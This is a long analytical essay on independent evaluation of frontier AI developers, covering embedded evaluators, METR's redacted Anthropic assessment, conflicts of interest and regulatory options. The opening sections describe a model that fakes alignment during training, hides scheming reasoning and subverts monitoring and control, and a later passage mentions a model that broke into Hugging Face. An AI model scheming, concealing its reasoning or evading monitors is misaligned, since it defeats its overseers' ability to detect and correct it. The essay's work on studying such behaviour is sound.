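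A model may show signs of scheming during training that are absent from the finished version. Suppose that halfway through training a model writes in its chain of thought that it is giving the answers its graders want so that it can keep its own goals. Further training might remove the goals, or it might remove only the writing. The final version's reasoning would look clean in both cases, so a tester who hadn't seen the earlier version would have less reason to check whether the goals remain. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, but thinks it likely. It also intends to carry out assessments during training, so it has an interest in the answer.

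At the lightest of Apollo's three levels of inspection, the evaluator tests versions of the model saved at various points in training. At the next level, the evaluator reads the training material and the model's attempts at training tasks. Reading these can show whether the developer rewarded the model for scheming, which testing the saved versions cannot establish.

In the third, the evaluator reviews the developer's decisions. If engineers see alarming reasoning and respond by adding examples of nicer reasoning, each correction may be sensible. But many such corrections together become hard to distinguish from training the model to conceal its thoughts. No single training file would show this, so an evaluator would need a log of what the engineers noticed and what they did about it. Developers, however, have an incentive to play down how often they intervened.

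This work also need not delay a release, because evaluators can do it while training continues. Protecting the company's secrets is harder. A company can protect information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves. But some secrets fit into a sentence, and an evaluator who learns one can't forget it. Companies usually protect these with legal agreements, much as they do with financial auditors.

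Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider can. Evaluators can contribute specialised knowledge of scheming, and several companies can benefit from the effort of acquiring it. But evaluators need access to acquire that knowledge, and companies hesitate to grant access to people who don't have it yet. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the stretch of training between two versions that behave differently. Six weeks or four months is short compared with the years Collins needed among physicists to acquire that kind of knowledge.

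### Checking claims or gathering evidence

For embedded evaluations, Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out this design as a minimal starting point, borrowing from independent auditing in other industries. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways its developers align and control it or its successors:

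1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model had reasoned about subversion, someone would have detected it.

A single clear counterexample can refute a specific claim, but verifying the claim is much harder, for the same reasons that make null results weak. Suppose a company has records of a million sessions in which a model worked on internal tasks, and an evaluator reads 3,000 of them at random without finding any subversion. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 sessions. A search aimed at suspicious sessions would do better, but then the evaluator depends on the monitor that flags them. The fourth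 claim is about that monitor, so much of the third claim depends on the fourth.

Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the field is not ready for verification. Companies don't yet make claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants evaluators to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as they can.

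The two proposals are more similar than they seem, because a falsified claim is also evidence. They differ mostly in what the public learns. An auditor can usefully report that a claim held up without showing why. Apollo counts this as an advantage in its July post, because a company can gain credibility without disclosing secrets. Cotra objects to relying on such verdicts, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluator had done a good job.

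### Conditions for credible embedding

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and SecureBio and the chief executive of Transluce also signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions, which the later agreements meet to very different degrees.

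| Condition | The 2026 agreements |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings | METR took no payment from Anthropic; Accenture is one of Anthropic's main business partners |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | Both companies chose several |
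| Openness about methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and redactions that are narrow and temporary | METR and Apollo can tell readers about redactions, which may include the evidence for a conclusion |
| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives an unwelcome finding | Gyges argues that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes |
| Access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees | METR comes close at Anthropic; Apollo sees only agreed material at OpenAI |

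Accenture seems unlikely to meet the first condition. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An unflattering report on Claude's safety would therefore hurt part of Accenture's own business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size may well meet those criteria, but they are weaker than the letter's condition. Anthropic presents the firm's commercial experience as an advantage, since Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice.

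The signatories do not think their list is complete. They want embedding to supplement other kinds of oversight, including more public information and wider access for independent researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative case so far began before any of the September promises. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If AI models help build better models, which then help even more, developers and governments could have much less time than they expect to deal with the dangers.

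METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the data included test results for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and the computing power used for training, and employee surveys. METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

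METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only abilities on well-specified tasks. METR calls the uncertainty high and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'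 models.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted material on this point.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was redacting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

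Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, who have to trust METR's judgment in weighing the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. A different team with the same access might have arrived at 1.4 instead of 2. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, any competent evaluator would have reached it, and readers would have had to trust only METR's honesty.

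An outside economic argument shows how much can depend on the interpretation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but attributes less than half of this to AI. Lorica reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power that researchers use for experiments, to find out which of their ideas work. One version of the argument uses this formula:

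rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose that progress has doubled. If only the labour term has grown, AI must have multiplied it by about 3.5, because 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. If the company has also doubled its computing power for research, AI only needs to have doubled the labour term. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, because otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test.

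Anyone can follow this argument without visiting Anthropic, but settling it would require figures on how the company uses its computing power, and Anthropic lists compute among the kinds of information it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The dispute also matters for policy, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing power for research would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

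### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

On the same day, METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the company's August 2026 report. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

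METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described how much AI had sped up its research as significant but less than a doubling. The company's private central estimate was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

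The public sentence was not false, but 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5%, and nobody can measure research productivity that precisely. A reader of the August report would have come away more confident than the company was. An outsider who only tested the models, even from the office next door, could not have found this discrepancy, because it was between two documents. The public learned of it because evaluators were embedded in the company.

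### Is access evidence?

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, states one objection in its title and asks how to make sure that the results of this access are useful. METR's assessment supports the objection in one respect, because METR obtained a great deal of evidence about Anthropic but the public received only a conclusion, a range and a description of what was missing. AP (2026) reported, citing an independent monitoring group, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and few of its readers had any way to check the claim.

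Anthropic replies that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the material and report reasoned conclusions about the risks. The company has a better case than usual for withholding details here, because explaining how to make AI research faster would help other companies do the same, which is the danger METR was investigating. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

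OpenAI faces a different objection, that it promised more access than it gave. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are voluntary and involve credible partners. But evaluators who see selected models and agreed records do not have an employee's access, and Mowshowitz thinks the announcement, which did not mention Altman's pledge, appears to retreat from it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's words had suggested. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

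OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. It describes them as a first phase and gives each evaluator the resources its task requires. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious about security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to make evaluators work on site with company equipment, as METR already does at Anthropic, but weaker reasons to limit what evaluators may look at there.

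Gyges objects that even full access would not make METR a real check on Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, but a company can ask METR to leave. In its principles, Apollo raises the related concern that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

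The number of evaluators matters more for ruling out problems than for finding them. Early in 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did much the same at OpenAI and got a similar result. But two and a half people could not establish that nothing was wrong in a company of thousands. Gyges is right about authority, because embedding evaluators gives them no power to act on what they find. Anthropic answers that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report it, or who should pay them.

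### Will evaluators come to think like their hosts?

People who share an office and confidential information tend to start sharing assumptions. Gyges thinks the problem is worse in METR's case because of its existing social ties to Anthropic's staff, which METR acknowledges. Even an honest embedded evaluator may stop recording a kind of failure that everyone else in the building treats as normal.

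METR's record gives some evidence that evaluators who work closely with a company can still criticise it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and in November, after eleven weeks inside the company, METR questioned whether Anthropic had described its own threshold correctly. Closeness might even make evaluators more sceptical, as it seems to have done with the missile engineers in MacKenzie's study. However, METR agreed with Anthropic in November that the risk was low, and an outsider can't tell whether METR would have been as quick to publish a conclusion that threatened the relationship. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which may help when evaluators hope to be hired by the company they are assessing.

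### Whom the public now relies on

Embedding makes the evaluators themselves less dependent on the company. In 2025 METR had to ask OpenAI whether training had distorted GPT-5's results, and could not check the answer. In 2026 it is due to work inside OpenAI, examining saved versions of a model from the company's largest reinforcement learning run and records of the model's behaviour, and choosing its own priorities within that run. This access lets METR check some of what it used to take on trust, though it still relies on the company for anything outside the agreed material.

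Everyone else shifts much of their dependence from the developer to the evaluator. This is an improvement for Hardwig's layperson, because the evaluator has a smaller stake in the answer. But the layperson also relies on the company's decisions about which evaluator to invite, what it may see and what it may publish.

According to Cotra, outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR are not lying, but they should not also have to trust that METR judged a difficult scientific question correctly if they can read the evidence themselves. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell competent evaluators from friendly ones, and would bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress.

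METR has worked in both ways within a few months. In August it published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, with an appendix on its methods but without the prompts or code it used. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as its authors. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for which it spent eleven weeks inside the company, could not do the same.

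## How could outsiders depend less on developers?

A company usually chooses which evaluators to invite, whether they work inside the company or test its models from their own offices. Outsiders could depend less on developers if other people had more of the expertise, or if the rules required less trust in anyone's judgment.

At present, developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. The same few outside organisations appear in different companies' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

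One response to this shortage is to let the companies police themselves. In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that the administration would like this and quotes a White House official who says the companies have the most expertise. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, lists extra expertise among the things outside assessors can provide.

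### Who else has the expertise?

| Source | What it can contribute | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Secret information about threats, and sometimes a legal right to see the model | Speed, and in smaller jurisdictions the budget |
| Specialists in biology or security | Knowledge of the hazard and of real attackers | Practice at getting the most out of a model |
| Universities | Statistics, and freedom to publish | Unreleased models, and legal protection |
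| Evaluators that work with several developers | Experience of many models, and comparisons between companies | Staff, and access that a company can't withdraw |

The United Kingdom has gone further than any other government in hiring its own testers. Its AI Security Institute says it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the NAAIMES guidance on elicitation.

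The European Union is also trying to gain a legal right to the access that other evaluators have to negotiate for. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules that would let the European Commission see a model's weights, inspect the computers it runs on, and have every kind of access that the company gives its own employees. A company could not refuse the Commission further access because of a critical report. But the Commission also needs people who know what to look for, and it buys some of that expertise from METR, which has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

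American reformers mostly want private auditors. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that most of these reformers think government is too bureaucratic to keep up with AI, and expect politics to interfere with its staffing and funding. State governments, which have passed the only American laws of this kind so far, have even smaller budgets than the federal government.

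Security specialists can tell developers what their tests leave out. Eric Syphard, who runs AI work at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to Axios that many evaluations do not measure how often models write software with security holes, or how much their answers vary with the prompt. A company that buys AI for its programmers needs to know both, and cannot learn them from a test of the model's best performance.

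University researchers can do a good deal without a developer's cooperation. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Generating facts about an unreleased model requires access to it, but William Fithian needed only METR's published data to find the weakness in its time horizons. Researchers can also test released models, though trying to provoke dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for people who do such work.

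Evaluators that work with several developers can notice when one company's figures look odd. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This breadth helped in its study of Anthropic, where adding other companies' models to the comparison lowered the estimated acceleration. But METR's website lists only 25 technical staff, and six of its people are now at Anthropic.

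### The people who know most

Hiring evaluators for their expertise tends to bring in people with ties to the companies. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where the mistakes tend to be, but has almost certainly worked for a developer. They may be friends with former colleagues and share their assumptions about which risks are serious. An evaluator also needs the company's goodwill to be invited again.

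Critics of several political persuasions say the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. According to Curi, they include some White House officials and AI executives, who also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement worry that AI could destroy humanity. METR attracted particular criticism after it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that it takes no money from the leading developers.

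Evaluators' funding is harder to separate from AI companies than that answer suggests. METR is funded by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens, which Gyges points out are the main thing these companies sell. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same pattern across the field, with rich people investing in AI companies and also funding charities that support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with similar links to BP and Shell.

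AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to judging models. Qualified people are indeed scarce. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions. Financial regulators also hire from the banks they supervise, for much the same reason.

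This is a good reason to let former employees work as evaluators, but not to let people assess a company that may be about to hire them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the independence standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind September's open letter on embedding. One question in the standard's checklist is whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor. In METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this elsewhere in its report, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No".

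Other fields already have better questions about conflicts of interest. The journal PNAS treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the previous 48 months. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines must count ties to competitors of the company whose drug they are discussing, and a panel member with such a tie may speak but not vote. Under that rule, Goodfire's position at OpenAI would need closer examination, since Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work because of the stake alone. No public information suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

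Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would deprive some teams of expertise that is hard to replace in a field this small. A team of six that excludes one member over a conflict might lose the only person who understood the training data. Requiring evaluators to disclose job talks and recent employment with developers would keep that person on the team, and the only drawback would be embarrassment.

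These ties matter most where readers cannot check the work, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. None of them shows that any finding was wrong.

People also disagree about how to pay evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, as established auditing industries do, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. METR avoids the problem of a paying client by taking donations, but this leaves it relying on a small circle of donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator would depend on one company for its income, and suggests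 that the Frontier Model Forum start it. Someone other than the developers would still have to decide who got the money, because otherwise evaluators would depend on the developers as a group.

### Alfour's case against evaluations

Gabriel Alfour, who advises the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that better rules on conflicts of interest would not address the main problem, and that evaluations do more harm than good. Alfour gives three reasons.

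Evaluations were supposed to trigger rules. If an evaluator found a dangerous ability in a model, the law would stop the company from releasing it. Alfour argues that no such law exists, and knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed. Meanwhile, evaluations attract money and talented people who could be campaigning for such a law.

Secondly, evaluations reverse the burden of proof. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree widely about how likely this is. Alfour thinks the companies should therefore have to show their research is safe before continuing. Instead, they are allowed to continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous, and the AI Security Institute admits that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

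Third, evaluators are not independent. Companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Alfour reports that people in the field have said they can't publicly oppose the companies without losing that access. The public may then take an evaluator's silence about extinction as a sign that there is nothing urgent to worry about.

Defenders of evaluations answer that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so the methods have to come first. They point to American drug law. Congress did not make manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective until 1962, after a public outcry. The requirement was possible partly because earlier laws had built up an agency to judge the proof. Defenders also cite existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which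 is evidence that evaluators do not always keep quiet, although none of the disagreements threatened a release.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, provides evidence on Alfour's first point. Its four researchers looked for public signs that anyone had acted on outside evaluations. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 as significant risks.

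The researchers found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of those 179, or 86%. An adequate response had to be specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company had to have documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

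Companies could have ignored far fewer than 86% of the warnings, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting anyone, would count as not having responded. Outsiders cannot find out the true share, which is the difficulty that evaluations were supposed to remove. The figures support Alfour strongly on binding action, because a legal order is hard to carry out in secret.

Alfour's conclusion that people should leave evaluation work to campaign does not follow as easily. Alfour has an interest here too, since ControlAI is one of the recommended alternatives. A law requiring companies to prove their systems are safe would need people who can judge the proof, and most of those people now work at evaluators, institutes or developers. The Belfer researchers propose formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food,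 drugs and transport. These would require a company to respond to a finding even if it disagreed.

### How can a novice choose between experts?

If a company does answer and disagrees, someone without the relevant expertise may have to decide who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in a 2001 paper, partly in reply to Hardwig. Goldman accepts that a novice can't judge a technical claim directly, but says the novice doesn't have to trust an expert blindly. He identifies five kinds of evidence the novice can use to decide which expert to believe.

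A minister might have two reports on the same model, one in which the developer puts it below the threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon and one in which an evaluator puts it above.

The minister can begin with the two sides' arguments. Goldman calls statements that only experts can assess "esoteric", and those that a novice can assess "exoteric". Most of this dispute is esoteric, but the minister can still see whether each side answers the other's objections. If the evaluator says that the developer's harness had a broken file tool, the minister can ask whether the developer has fixed the tool and run the test again. An expert who keeps meeting objections with good replies may well know more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply can also be a matter of style, and the developer has a further advantage here because it has a communications department, while the evaluator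 may have signed an agreement that forbids it to mention its best evidence.

The minister could also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns that these numbers mean little if the experts only repeat what they have heard, like the followers of a guru. Suppose that after reading the reports the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is over the threshold, and a second evaluator then says it is. If that evaluator would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the chance rises to 80%. If the second evaluator always repeats the first, the chance stays at 50%. If it copies half the time and works independently otherwise, the chance rises only to 60%.

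The minister therefore needs to know what each evaluator did on its own. METR and the AI Security Institute are separate organisations, but the Institute is one of METR's donors and partners, and both may have used the harness the developer recommended. Three rival developers who all find the evaluator too strict also share an interest in lenient standards.

Appraisals by other experts include degrees, professional licences and reputation. AI evaluation has no recognised degree or licence, so people use substitutes. One is past work at a leading developer, which the minister has to treat as both a qualification and a possible conflict of interest. Another is a record of many invitations from developers, though that partly reflects the opinion of the companies under scrutiny. The minister would do better to ask a virologist who works for neither side whether the evaluator's test was sensible,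 and a statistician whether its sample was large enough.

Interests are easier for a novice to judge. The developer loses money if the minister delays the release. The evaluator's interests conflict. It wants the company to invite it back, which favours a mild report, but its donors may worry about AI, which favours an alarming one. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra was credible partly because it was expensive for the company. Goldman adds that a bias may affect a whole field, in which case agreement within the field is less reassuring. The critics make this complaint about effective altruism, and developers' shared commercial interests raise the same worry about them.

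Goldman thinks past track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice who can't judge a prediction when an expert makes it can sometimes check later whether it came true. For example, few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone can go outside on the day and look. Someone who has made many such predictions correctly probably has real expertise, even if the novice doesn't understand the method.

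For AI, the minister has very little of this evidence. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and specialists overestimated how much 2025 chatbots would help beginners in a laboratory. These are single cases, and nobody kept a systematic record of who expected what. The developer and the evaluator may never have made a clear prediction about the same event.

### Rules that require less trust

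A minister shouldn't have to go through all this for every model. Rules made in advance can settle some disputes or make them matter less.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the example of two evaluators with different miss rates, a null result from the worse test left a 13% chance that the model had the dangerous ability. If a regulator must prove danger, the company can release that model. If the company must instead show that the chance is below 5%, it can't release the model on that result, and it has a reason to pay for the better test, where a null result would lower the chance to 2.4%. Under this second rule, the company would also weaken its own case, rather than the regulator's, by withholding details of its training.

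Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers should have to justify the assumptions behind their tests. Current practice is closer to the opposite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations, because the company had promised to work with third parties only if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill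 undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

Even if the burden is on developers, someone still needs the expertise to choose the 5% and recognise a weak justification. A large company can also produce more documents than a small agency can read.

Regulators can also allow for the elicitation gap with a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load. If experts think a model that solves half the tasks in a test would be dangerous, regulators could require stronger safeguards at a much lower score. The right margin depends on how much testers tend to miss. On CORE-Bench, a better harness raised one model's score by 36 points. A margin that size would lower the threshold to 14%, which would also subject many harmless models to the stronger safeguards. The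 same margin might be far too large for an easier test and too small for some hacking tests.

A regulator could base the margin on a record of cases where a second team got a higher score from a model than the first team did. The margin would be large enough to cover the difference in, say, nine out of ten of those cases. A company could earn a smaller margin if it let strong outside teams try hard and they barely raised its models' scores. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies, because the next model may differ from all the earlier ones.

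Using several evaluators helps most when they are likely to make different mistakes, as a security company, a university and a government institute probably would. Each team should write down its conclusion before it sees the others', so that the results stay independent, and the regulator should publish the disagreements. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to learn a rival's secrets. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to happen.

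Scored forecasts could provide the track records that Goldman's novice lacks. Before each release, the developer and the evaluator would state the probability of an event that anyone can recognise, for example that an outside team will get the model to complete a specified simulated attack within six months. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

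Suppose that for each of ten models the developer gives the event a 5% chance and the evaluator gives it 30%. If the event happens for three of them, the developer scores 0.27 and the evaluator 0.21, where lower is better. If it happens for only one, the developer scores 0.09 and the evaluator 0.13. The minister can compare these scores without knowing anything about hacking.

Ten forecasts are too few to show much about a forecaster's accuracy, and even ten may take a year or more to collect. No one can build a track record on catastrophes, so the questions have to be about smaller events, which may not predict catastrophes. Companies would also prefer easy questions, so someone independent should set the questions. Still, scored forecasts take few resources and need no access to secrets, and the scoring would penalise an alarmist evaluator as much as a complacent developer.

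If evaluators were licensed, the minister could rely on a public body's appraisal of them. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was competent, could keep secrets safe and had no serious conflicts of interest, and it could lose the licence for bad work. American auditors of public companies already answer to an oversight board of this kind. Registration is much weaker, since it mainly gives the government a list of evaluators.

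Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators only to register with the US Department of Commerce. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the criticism that evaluators would not need a licence. Without licensing, a developer could hire the most lenient registered firm every year. Even qualified accountants can give in to the pressure to keep a client, as when the auditor Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at Enron, a valuable client. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill, but that part concerned the bill's effect on state laws rather than licensing.

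California has considered rules in between. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a 2025 bill that would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before certain audits. The state would publish information about the auditors and keep any reports of misconduct for ten years after they left the register. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses another bill, which would set up a commission on AI safety standards.

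Whoever grants the licences needs enough expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. If the only people with that expertise come from the existing organisations, they may write requirements that suit themselves and exclude newcomers. Requiring a licence only for tests that the law relies on would therefore be safer. The West Virginia engineers who caught Volkswagen didn't need permission to publish, and neither did the company that found more hacking ability in GPT-5 than OpenAI had found.

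Demand for auditors could also grow faster than supply. Illinois requires auditors to check whether companies do what they have promised. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Irwin thinks unlikely to pass in this Congress, would also have them judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. California once planned to require yearly audits of developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, it postponed the requirement until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped it to satisfy opponents. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer that they are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the evaluating until there are enough private auditors.
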